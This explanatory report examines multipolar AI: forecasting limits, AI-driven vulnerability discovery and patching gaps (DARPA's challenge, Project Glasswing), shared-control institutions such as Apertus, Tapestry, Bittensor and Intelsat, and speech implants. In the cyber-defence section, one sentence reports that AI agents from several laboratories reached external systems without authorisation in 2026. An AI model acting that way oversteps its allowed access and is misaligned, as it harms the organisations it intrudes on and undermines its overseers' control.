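Tournament organisers choose questions they can settle clearly within a few months. Many important decisions involve much longer periods, and no one has been able to test modern AI forecasters over several years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an advantage on such long-term questions.

Decision-makers also need to know what will happen if they act. A town council considering a flood barrier, for example, needs to compare the chance of flooding with and without it. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Even an accurate answer could mislead the council, because towns build barriers where floods are likely, so towns with barriers may flood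 more often than towns without them. The council needs to know how the barrier itself would affect flooding, and tournaments rarely test forecasts of this kind.

Better data could give independent forecasters an advantage over general models. Mantic supplies its system with specialised datasets behind paywalls, and people can still collect information that isn't online. Research tools also need unpublished results and laboratories to test their suggestions. An AI system can propose thousands of nanobodies in the time it takes a laboratory to make 92, so whoever owns the laboratory decides which ones to pursue.

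Automated forecasts already have buyers, including the British government, for which Mantic has worked. But Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with Preseen, suggests that using forecasts may now be harder than making them accurate. An official who is told that a shortage has a 30% probability still has to decide whether to buy reserves. A public agency could test whether forecasts help by deciding in advance what probability would trigger a purchase, asking forecasters who use different models for their estimates, and publishing the results whether or not the shortage occurs.

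## Field evidence on AI in cyber defence

Cyber defence matters especially in a multipolar world, because power wouldn't stay comparable for long if one member could break into the others' computers at will. Since 2025, companies and researchers have used AI to search for flaws in widely used software. They find far more flaws than before, but people have fixed only a small share.

### Why dispersed power needs easy defence

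In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin argues that small communities can stay independent next to powerful neighbours when defence is easy, but he expects a war of all against all, ending in rule by the strongest, when it is hard. He therefore thinks people who want power to stay dispersed should speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, from air filters that slow an epidemic to cryptography that protects personal data.

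He adds that these defences shouldn't depend on a central authority, because that authority may be the source of the danger. He also criticises people who want to decentralise AI but pay little attention to defence. If attacking stays easy, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone offering protection and then staying in charge permanently.

One objection that Buterin found especially compelling is that there may be no time to build all these defences if very capable AI is only a few years away. Governments would then also have to slow down the dangerous work. He suggests making people liable for the harm AI does. The owners of any equipment that an AI takes over would also be liable, which would give them a reason to secure it.

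If liability weren't enough, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a weekly approval. Each approval would cover every chip or none, so the bodies couldn't favour one owner over another. But any one of them could halt most large-scale AI, which would give each body a lot of the central power the plan is meant to avoid.

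### What happens when both sides search harder

AI helps both attackers and defenders find software flaws, so it isn't obvious which side gains. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat the problem as two separate searches in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). Suppose the defender's software contains N unknown flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds D. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is A × (N − D)/N.

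The table applies this to software with ten flaws when both sides find the same number. The last column adds a complication that is not in their model.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all its finds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes half its finds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

In the middle column, more searching helps the attacker at first, because two short searches rarely turn up the same flaws. Later it helps the defender, who by then has found nearly all the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe the same pattern for armies. A small defending force leaves gaps along a border where an invader can concentrate, until the force is large enough to cover the whole border.

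Their model assumes that no new flaws appear during the search, which is rarely true of software still in development. It also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use similar tools and tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better.

Garfinkel and Dafoe count a flaw as closed once the defender finds it, but in practice someone has to write a fix and users have to install it. If the defender fixes only a fraction f of the flaws it finds, the attacker can expect A × (1 − fD/N) usable flaws. When f is one half or less, this number keeps rising as both sides search harder, so more searching never starts to favour the defender, and better search tools could make everyone less safe.

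*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, because the goal is to push it towards defence either way. Raising f is one way to do that.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, tested how well AI could find and patch software flaws. The teams built fully autonomous systems that used language models to do both, as *SoK* (2026) describes. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the final had 63 planted flaws in 54 million lines of code based on real software. The seven finalists together found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

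Together, the seven systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced 11 patches for flaws of this kind. All 11 patches were for programs written in Java, not C, the language of most operating systems. These are combined totals, so a user of any one system should expect less.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. According to its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a successful task could be a confirmed flaw, a patch, an assessment of a bug report or a combination of these, so $152 is not the cost of repairing a flaw. The presentation puts the finalists' total spending at $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found. A single buyer would probably pay less, because seven teams searched the same code and often found the same flaws.

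DARPA then offered prizes for work on real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux. Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the tools. Theori, which came third in the contest, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some firms thought their own security staff were sufficient, and others wanted help but couldn't get internal approval.

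### Thousands of flaws found, few fixed

The largest search for software flaws so far began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that people, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws the model rated high or critical. They found that about 91% were real and 62% were high or critical.

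The table shows how many of the open-source flaws were reported to the software's maintainers and how many they fixed. The May figures for reports and fixes come from Anthropic's dashboard, as recorded by Openwall (2026). The November figures come from an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

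| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,083 |
| Known fixes | 97 | 217 |
| Known fixes as a share of reports | 6% | 4% |

Maintainers fixed about five flaws a week between the two dates. At that rate, they would need about 18 years to clear the existing reports, even if no more arrived.

In May, Anthropic said that many maintainers were still within the customary 90 days for fixing a flaw before its details become public. That no longer explains much, because even if all 217 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, only 14% of those reports had led to a known fix more than five months later. Anthropic also said that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the true number of fixes is higher by an unknown amount.

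As of May, maintainers had patched just 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch, but that average can include only completed patches.

Repairs go much faster when an organisation has paid staff working on its own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

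### Too few maintainers and slow users

Much open-source software depends on a handful of people. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* reports that 11 of 23 critical projects on one list have only one or two maintainers. AI has given maintainers many more security reports to read. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, the team behind the encryption library OpenSSL used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained that researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

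These duplicates support Garfinkel and Dafoe's suggestion that automated searches would overlap, but overlap protects defenders only if they fix the flaws they find. Suppose there are ten flaws and each side finds five. If the defender fixes everything it finds, the attacker is left with an average of 2.5 usable flaws when the searches are independent, and none when they overlap completely. If the defender fixes only 4% of what it finds, those figures are 4.9 and 4.8.

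False alarms add to maintainers' work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analysed by November, 19 weren't security flaws and six were real but minor. Anthropic claims that 94% of its findings across all projects are genuine, so curl may be unusual. Anthropic has also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked to see everything.

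A patch protects nobody until users install it. An executive at the software company Red Hat said in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* that the largest American companies take over 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. Red Hat sells help with this problem, so it benefits if the figure is alarming. Smaller firms may well be slower. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks and only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password.

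### Small organisations lose their obscurity

Murphy and Stone argue that this neglect was often a reasonable gamble, because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Suppose an attack on a small clinic has a 10% chance of bringing in $2,000. It is worth $200 on average, so nobody will attempt it if the labour costs $1,000. If AI cuts that cost to $20, the clinic becomes a target even though nothing about it has changed. They add that the fear of prison also restrained human attackers.

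In 2026, AI agents from several laboratories reached external systems without authorisation. Such an agent doesn't choose its targets for money, and the threat of prison doesn't deter it, so a small organisation can no longer assume that having little worth stealing keeps it safe. Buterin's proposal to make the owners of hijacked equipment liable would push small organisations to improve their security, but it could also bankrupt a charity for failing to stop a large company's agent.

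### Who gets the best defensive tools

According to IT Brew's *CSA warns IT pros to prepare for ‘flood of vulnerabilities’* (2026), Anthropic first invited only about 40 organisations to use Mythos Preview, including Apple, Google and Amazon Web Services. It has since admitted many more. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages from September 2026. OpenAI says that the public version refuses advanced hacking requests and that a programme called Daybreak is meant to extend access with looser restrictions.

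Anthropic says it imposed the restriction because no company has safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tools for detecting flaws may also help attackers. A few recipients can protect many people because, for example, a repair by Apple reaches every customer who updates their phone. The restriction also gives the first defenders a head start of six to seven months, which is how far open-weight models currently lag in hacking ability.

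But more than six months after April, most of the flaws that Anthropic has reported in open-source software still have no known fix. The head start has mostly helped companies with engineers to spare. Large companies' repairs also don't fix a hospital's own booking system or badly configured network, which the hospital would have to check itself.

The developer's control over access is a problem even if it chooses carefully. It can turn away a competitor, and rejected applicants have nobody to appeal to. Outsiders also have trouble checking the developer's reasons. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic withholds the details and just says "trust us". Some of this secrecy is justified because details of unfixed flaws would help attackers, but an independent auditor could review those details without publishing them.

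Governments may also restrict who can use a model, whatever its developer decides. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that the US administration applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release in June 2026, and that Anthropic then disabled customer access. A defender abroad who relied on the model would have lost it because of a US government decision.

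The systems from DARPA's contest offer a partial alternative, because DARPA required the finalists to release them as open source. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, which finished second, told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 searching a large code base with Claude. He was promoting a cheaper rival, so the cost comparison needs independent testing. The contest systems also rely on language models, and in the final they made 1.9 million queries using credits from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. An organisation could presumably connect an open-weight model instead, but the system might then find fewer flaws.

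Restricting access to the strongest models for several months seems reasonable while so many flaws remain unfixed. The case would be stronger if the developer published its criteria, let an outside body hear appeals and reserved some places for hospitals, small utilities and open-source maintainers.

### Public testing, bounties and disclosure by the NSA

Duettmann proposes almost the opposite in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*. She wants developers to open their models to the public earlier, because many users will find problems that internal red-teaming misses. She calls this collective intelligence cost-free, but the experience of open-source projects suggests otherwise, since somebody has to read every report. A large AI company can handle that work more easily than two volunteers can. But opening a model like Mythos Preview to everyone would also give attackers the abilities that Glasswing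 is meant to keep from them. Early public testing therefore suits models whose misuse would do limited damage.

She also suggests bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) that explicitly encourage people to search with AI. Stenberg ended curl's paid bounty in January 2026 because low-quality AI-generated reports had overwhelmed the project. DARPA's follow-up prizes, which paid out $830,000, went better. DARPA reviewed each team's proposal beforehand and tracked how the team worked with maintainers. A bounty that pays only for patches the maintainer accepts, not for reports alone, would probably keep most of the benefit.

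Her third proposal would require the National Security Agency to disclose flaws to companies, giving them time to repair each one before it became public and, ideally, money or technical help. The US government already decides which flaws to disclose through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but agencies can argue for keeping a flaw secret, and the public learns little about how many they withhold.

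The WannaCry attack of May 2017 supports her case only in part. It disrupted hospitals across Britain through a flaw that the NSA had known about and kept for its own use. Earlier disclosure would have helped, but Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, and many victims hadn't installed it.

One argument for keeping a flaw secret is that an attacker is unlikely to find it independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the best study available in 2019 supported this, though not conclusively. If AI tools now lead many people to the same flaws, as Torvalds's complaint suggests, others are more likely to find a flaw that the NSA keeps secret, and the case for disclosure gets stronger.

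### What the counts leave out

Counts of flaws measure the work defenders have done, not the attacks they prevented. Garrity says almost nobody is exploiting the flaws found through Glasswing. This might mean that defenders fixed them before attackers could use them, that they weren't very useful to attackers, or that attackers are using them undetected, in which case the intrusions wouldn't appear in any of these figures.

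The counts also don't show how many flaws remain, which in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model determines whether more searching helps attackers or defenders. Two separate searches of the same program could provide an estimate. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's flaws. If it also found about 40% of all the flaws, there are roughly 200 in total. Teams using similar AI models would find more of the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low, so the teams should use methods that are as different as possible.

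More money is now going into repairs. IBM and Red Hat have announced a $5 billion project with 20,000 engineers to find flaws and distribute tested patches. In July 2026 the US government launched Gold Eagle, which is to become a clearinghouse for flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. It could remove duplicate reports before they reach maintainers. It would also hold a long list of unfixed flaws, and one of its planned partners is the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. Gold Eagle's rules should therefore forbid agencies from using those flaws for spying.

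Small projects need people to write and test patches as well as people to report problems. Small organisations need automatic updates and a security check they can afford. The most useful measure of progress would be the time from the first report of a flaw until most users have installed the fix, with separate figures for large companies and for everyone else.

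## Case studies of institutions that share control of AI

Companies with paid security staff repaired their software quickly while volunteers fell behind. A similar gap in resources keeps most organisations from building large models, so some pool money, machines or data. These groups differ in what they share. One publishes everything but makes the decisions itself, while another lets anyone contribute under rules that a few people control.

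### Apertus, a public model from Switzerland

In September 2025, two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, released Apertus, a pair of language models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). The team published the weights, the training code, intermediate versions and scripts for reproducing the training data. Outsiders can therefore check what data the models were trained on, or retrain them from scratch if they have enough chips.

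The training data contain 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the tokens are not in English. The team left out websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even where older copies of the web still included them. It also ignored some tokens when calculating the model's errors, so the model never learns to predict those tokens and is much less likely to recite a long passage word for word. In tests, this worked even for texts the model had seen 128 times.

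CSCS provided the computing time as a grant. The main run for the larger model took about 6 million chip-hours on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips. Renting that time at an assumed $2 to $3 per chip-hour would cost $12–18 million, excluding salaries, earlier experiments and failed runs.

Apertus's training run used about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 14 times as much as Covenant-72B and about 70% of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. V4 Pro came out seven months later and nearly matched GPT-5, but Apertus did worse on most tests than open-weight models of the same size released nine to twelve months before it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the chatbot versions.

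| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | The same in many languages (Global-MMLU) | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Common sense in many languages (HellaSwag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 69.6 | 62.7 | 30.8 | 55.3 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 77.9 | 61.3 | 44.3 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87.5 | 77.8 | 60.3 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.6 | 77.7 | 67.8 | 51.5 |

A shortage of chips can't fully explain Apertus's weaker results. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that, unlike most other developers, they had not yet used reinforcement learning, which improves mathematics and coding. Publishing the data can't fully explain the results either, because OLMo-2 is just as open and beats Apertus in English with less than half the parameters. Apertus does best on multilingual tests, the area its developers focused on.

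Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that some early users called the model "unusable", but that it passed four million downloads within a year. Downloads are weak evidence of use, since one organisation may download a model many times and never deploy it. Named users are better evidence, and an interview with the project, published by the IT firm ti&m, mentions regular use by the canton of Ticino and pilots at the Federal Supreme Court and the City of Zurich. According to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*, the canton runs its translation tool in its own data centre. The tool previously used Mixtral, a French open-weight model, and the canton switched to Apertus partly because Mixtral's developer had not published the full training data.

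Version 1.5, released in July 2026, also handles images and audio. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reports that the next version, due in 2027, is in training and will be the largest model the project can train on its own infrastructure. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, justifies the expense by saying that Switzerland can't count on access to foreign AI. Blick gives the example of June 2026, when US export controls led Anthropic to cut off Claude customers. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* says the project isn't meant to compete with frontier models.

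Users of Apertus have no vote on what the Swiss institutions build next, but nobody can take the current version away from them. That guaranteed access is valuable to a canton with documents to translate. However, Apertus would do little to restrain a company whose models were far more capable.

### Project Tapestry, a federated consortium

Project Tapestry is based on the opposite belief, that people won't adopt a model they control if it is much weaker than the leading ones. The AI Alliance (2026), a nonprofit coalition of more than 200 organisations, chaired by an IBM employee, launched the project on 8 April 2026. It held a planning workshop in Paris in May and announced in June that BharatGen, a publicly funded Indian developer, would anchor India's part.

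AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* describes a repeating cycle:

1. The consortium trains a shared base model.
2. Each participant, or node, continues training it on its own machines with its own data.
3. The node sends back changes to the weights and keeps the data.
4. Reviewers check the changes, combine those they accept, and can later undo any single contribution.
5. Every node receives the improved base and may also keep a version of its own.

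This is federated learning at the scale of countries and institutions. Christopher Nguyễn, the chief architect, wants the design itself to prevent "capture", in which a participant loses what it helped to build because someone else changed strategy.

AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* reported the first results on 1 September 2026, from two trials across four sites in India, Australia and the United States. The sites exchanged weights but no training data. When a site dropped off the network, the others continued with the latest update they had. However, merging the weights half as often, with the same total training, made the result about a third worse. That seems much worse than the small decline DiLoCo's developers reported, perhaps because the sites had different data, which made their copies of the model diverge.

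The Indian site also had more chips and a faster network than the Australian one. It finished first and merged only a couple of its partner's updates. Unequal resources could therefore turn a partnership into one country's model with small contributions from others.

The formula for merging sets how much influence each site has over the shared model. Suppose training in India raises a certain weight by 0.10 and training in Australia lowers it by 0.10. If both sites count equally, the weight doesn't change. If each site counts in proportion to its computing power and India has 80% of the total, the weight rises by 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. Across billions of weights, the choice of formula determines whose language and habits the model reflects.

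The AI Alliance promises a training run that no single authority controls, but its operating model also calls for "centralized technical integration". These are hard to reconcile, since whoever reviews the updates decides what enters the base model. A node that is always overruled can leave with its data and its latest version of the model, but it won't receive later improvements.

Another trial tested whether further training on a country's own texts would make a model reflect that country's culture. The training changed the model's answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. The AI Alliance deserves credit for publishing this result, which is awkward for a project meant to give each country a model suited to its values.

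Tapestry's largest gaps are still money and governance. Participants at the Paris workshop named data, computing power, funding and people as the obstacles. The project plans a small base model by the end of 2026 and a frontier-scale effort from summer 2027 at the earliest, if it finds enough chips, data and capital. So far it has shown that institutions in different countries can train a model together, but not that they can produce a competitive one.

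### Bittensor, a network that pays in tokens

Bittensor, the blockchain that Covenant AI used for its 72-billion-parameter run, funds AI-related work by creating new tokens, called TAO, every day and paying them to the people who do the work. It has more than a hundred "subnets", each with a task. In each subnet, miners do the work, validators score it, and the owner writes the rules. Miners receive 41% of the subnet's rewards, validators 41%, and the owner 18%. People who buy the tokens ultimately pay for the work.

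Validators' scores count in proportion to their stake, the number of tokens that they and their backers have committed. For each miner, the network uses the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake support. Suppose one validator holds 55% of the stake and gives a miner zero, while nine others hold the remaining 45% and rate that miner highly. The miner gets nothing, and adding a thousand machines to the subnet would not change who decides.

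In *Bittensor Protocol: The Bitcoin in Decentralized AI?* (2025), Elizabeth Lui and Jiahao Sun examined all 64 subnets then active. They found that stake and rewards were highly concentrated, and that rewards depended far more on stake than on the quality of the work. Sun runs a competing network, but the blockchain's records are public, so others can check the calculation. Lui and Sun propose limiting how much stake counts for any one wallet. A large holder could avoid this limit by splitting tokens among many wallets, so enforcing it would require a way to tell who owns each wallet.

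In July 2024, a thief stole about $8 million worth of tokens from Bittensor users. The Opentensor Foundation, which supported the network's development and ran the machines that confirmed transactions, stopped the whole chain from processing them. This was probably the right decision, since it prevented further thefts, but it also showed that in an emergency one organisation could halt a network whose miners were spread around the world.

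Covenant AI's run therefore distributed the machines much more widely than control over the run. Participants depended on the company's validator, the company depended on rewards from Bittensor, and large token holders influenced those rewards. Since 2025, investors have also affected each subnet's income by buying or selling its own token. A company in Covenant AI's position can move its software and staff to another network, but it would lose that income.

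### Joint projects of middle powers

Governments outside the United States and China have money and legal authority that start-ups lack. Chatham House argues that four trends could make the AI market multipolar: spending on military technology, closer ties between AI companies and their own governments, the wish to depend less on foreign suppliers, and fear that the boom in AI investment will collapse. It separates the race to build the best models from the races to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it, in which smaller countries have better chances.

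This is a reasonable forecast about markets, though Chatham House calls its conclusions speculative. A country with a thriving AI applications industry can still depend on foreign models. Closer ties between companies and governments could also concentrate power within each country, even if they spread it among countries.

*Three principles for growing an AI ecosystem* (Taylor, Kehler and colleagues, 2025) mentions a more ambitious option, an "Airbus for AI" in which the national laboratories of several middle powers work together. France and Germany founded Airbus in 1970, other European countries joined, and governments lent it money for new aircraft. It first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003. Airbus is an encouraging example of what patient governments can do together, but 33 years is a long time in AI, where the leader changes every few months.

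European countries already own supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, founded in 2018, in which the European Union and national governments share the cost. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 chips of the same type that Apertus used. If each chip ran as fast as in the Apertus run, the whole machine would need about 100 days to perform as much computation as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, and about 15 days to perform as much as V4 Pro used.

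Europe's governments own enough chips for a large AI training run, at least by the standards of 2025. But JUPITER also serves climate scientists, physicists and many others, and a three-month run would shut all of them out. Somebody would need the authority to make that choice, and each government that helped pay for the machine would have a reason to object.

### Intelsat as a model for a shared international project

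A treaty organisation could have that authority. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite system. The United States had the technology to build the system alone, but chose to share it to compete with the Soviet Union for influence in developing countries and to avoid a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. The US, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in 1964, and Intelsat's satellites covered every continent by 1969.

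Members invested money, paid for their use of the system and received a share of the returns. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected telephone traffic, which gave the US 60.1%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so at least one European country had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days over certain matters, such as budgets and launches, the threshold fell to 8.5%, so Europe could no longer block the decision.

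These terms favoured the US, which in return had to promise its allies a later renegotiation. Under the permanent agreements of 1973, the US could hold no more than 40% of the votes. Intelsat then lost business to national and regional satellites and to fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001. The end of the Cold War had removed much of the US's original reason to support Intelsat.

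Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a draft treaty based on this history. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would hold 52% of the shares, and the other founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Most decisions would require a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Releasing weights, deploying a model or changing its basic goals would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

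The founders together hold 67% of the shares, just over the two-thirds threshold, so if one of the larger founders refused, the US would need votes from outside the group. But companies may buy shares without getting votes. If they bought the whole 23% and only countries' shares counted, the US share would rise from 52% to 67.5% (52/77). The US would then pass the threshold alone, and the only remaining check would be the consent of five other founders.

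Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Countries that refused to stop such training would lose access to AI-related trade. Forethought wants this monopoly, at least for a short time, because it would let the project slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it. To stop the US from seizing control, each founder would hold parts of the encrypted weights and have a switch that could shut down the data centres.

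Such a body would be a single project with several owners. It would be unipolar to other countries and companies, because they could not overrule it. Control among its members would stay multipolar only as long as the encryption and the switches worked against a member that housed half of the data centres, and nobody has tested either safeguard against a government.

Intelsat's history is also weaker evidence than it seems that partners in an AI project could renegotiate their terms. The allies gained votes because everyone expected America's technical lead to shrink. In an AI project the lead might grow, and the draft treaty postpones permanent terms, possibly until five years after AGI arrives. By then the US might have little need for its partners. Intelsat's members could also eventually build rival satellites, whereas the treaty would forbid the equivalent.

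*Superintelligence* and other works on a decisive lead help to explain why Forethought would accept these risks. Forethought's note still calls the idea tentative and names concentration of power as one of its main worries. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* favours a looser arrangement, in which investors from many countries own shares in AI companies under a government's rules, and argues that this would be more practical if AGI is near. The arrangement would spread the profits, but a foreigner with a few shares would have almost no say, and the government that writes the rules would keep most of the power.

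### Rules that keep entry open

Governments can also leave AI development to others and make it easier for newcomers to compete. The most direct way is to provide public computing power. Apertus depended on it, and so does BharatGen. India has allocated BharatGen 13,640 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Analytics India Magazine. That is more than three times as many chips as Apertus used. But officials choose who gets the chips, so a government could favour developers who please it. Distributing computing power through several independent funds, or by lottery among qualified applicants, would reduce that danger.

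Data cooperatives give people joint control over data that developers need. Members of MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, store their health data in personal accounts and choose which studies may use them. Each member has one vote in running the cooperative. A developer who needs 50,000 medical records can do without one patient, but has to negotiate if 50,000 refuse together. A 2025 study by the Decentralization Research Center and the Project Liberty Institute presents such cooperatives as a scalable alternative to the centralised data economy. A cooperative's bargaining power depends on having data that developers can't get elsewhere, which is more likely for rare diseases than for ordinary text.

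Interoperability rules make it easier to leave a supplier. The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor and, from January 2027, forbids them to charge for the move. A similar rule for AI assistants could make it easier for people to leave a disloyal assistant by letting them take their stored preferences with them.

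Competition authorities have enforced rival AI chatbots' access to a platform in at least one case. In 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses to exclude general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT from January 2026, while its own assistant stayed in the app. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the change during an investigation, and Meta then exempted Italian phone numbers.

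The Italian order worked because it came before the rivals had lost their users. Full competition cases usually take much longer. The European Commission began investigating Google's shopping search in 2010, fined the company in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024. A start-up that loses access to its customers can't wait 14 years. The Italian order mainly helped other large companies, such as OpenAI, by keeping one channel open for them. It did not help anyone else build a model.

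### Budgets beside those of the largest companies

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. The table shows how long they would take to spend each shared project's budget at that rate, which is about $83 million an hour.

| Project | Amount | Time for the four companies to spend it |
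|---|---|---|
| Sale of shares in Comsat, the US company that managed Intelsat | $200 million, about $2 billion in today's money | 1 day |
| JUPITER | About €500 million, including several years of operation | 7 hours |
| Bittensor's new tokens for one year | About $390 million, at an assumed $300 per token | Under 5 hours |
| BharatGen | Close to ₹1,000 crore, roughly $110 million, apart from its chips | 80 minutes |
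| Main Apertus run | $12–18 million, estimated from chip-hours | About 10 minutes |

The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the companies also spend this money on ordinary cloud services and on running models for billions of users. But even if they spent only a hundredth of it on training new models, that would be $7 billion, which is more than any of the shared projects could match by being thriftier.

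At that price, Bittensor, which has no government behind it, would create more value in a year than India has given BharatGen in cash. But the money is split among more than a hundred subnets, many of which do not train models, and the total shrinks whenever the token's price falls.

### What the surviving cases have in common

A single case can prove that an arrangement is possible, but not how often similar attempts succeed. Apertus shows that public institutions can train and maintain a large, fully open model, and Intelsat shows that a dominant country will sometimes give up votes. Consortia that collapse early leave few documents, and most accounts of the surviving ones come from the people who ran them. Apertus, Tapestry and the AI side of Bittensor are also too young to show what happens when a founder leaves or a government loses interest.

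It is also hard to tell which feature of a case led to its outcome. Switzerland had a new supercomputer, two excellent universities and a government that trusted them. A country that copied the legal structure but lacked these advantages might produce a much worse model.

| Case | Who decides | Who pays | What a member or user keeps after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Two universities and CSCS | Swiss public institutions | Weights, code and the means to rebuild the data |
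| Tapestry | Central reviewers, with permanent governance still to come | Participants and sponsors, with most funding still to find | Its own data and its own version of the model |
| Bittensor | Large token holders, and in 2024 the foundation | Buyers of tokens | Its machines and software |
| Early Intelsat | The US, with some allied votes | Members | Its ground stations and technical knowledge |
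| Forethought's draft treaty | The US on most questions | Members and investors | Probably little, since it has stopped training frontier models |

The projects that lasted had a funder who did not need to profit from the product or, in Bittensor's case, investors who hoped the token's price would rise. Much depends on the funder's motive, since support for Intelsat faded after the Cold War. The lasting projects also had somebody who could settle technical disputes, such as Comsat or the CSCS engineers. Complete equality among contributors seems uncommon and unnecessary.

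Being able to leave with something useful probably protects members better than a vote does. Unlike a minority shareholder, who can lose every vote, a canton with its own copy of the weights can ignore decisions it dislikes. This protection weakens as the best models improve, since a model that was adequate in 2025 may be too weak to be useful by 2028. An institution that wants to keep power dispersed therefore has to keep producing new models that its members can take with them, and it needs funding for each one.

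## Early laboratory work on brain interfaces and brain emulation

Neurotechnology is the most speculative group on Duettmann's list in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*. It is meant to add more kinds of mind, whereas shared institutions give more people a say over the same AI models. Brain implants already let a few people with paralysis hold conversations, but brain emulation has got only about as far as simple models of a fly.

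### How fast people communicate through an implant

The best-documented user of a speech implant is a man with ALS, a disease that has left him paralysed and very hard to understand. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) identifies him as Casey Harrell. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the speech muscles. When he tries to speak, a neural network uses their signals to estimate which sound he is attempting, and a language model then picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

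Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* that Harrell used the system for more than 3,800 hours in just under two years and kept a full-time job. He communicated almost two million words at an average of 56 words per minute.

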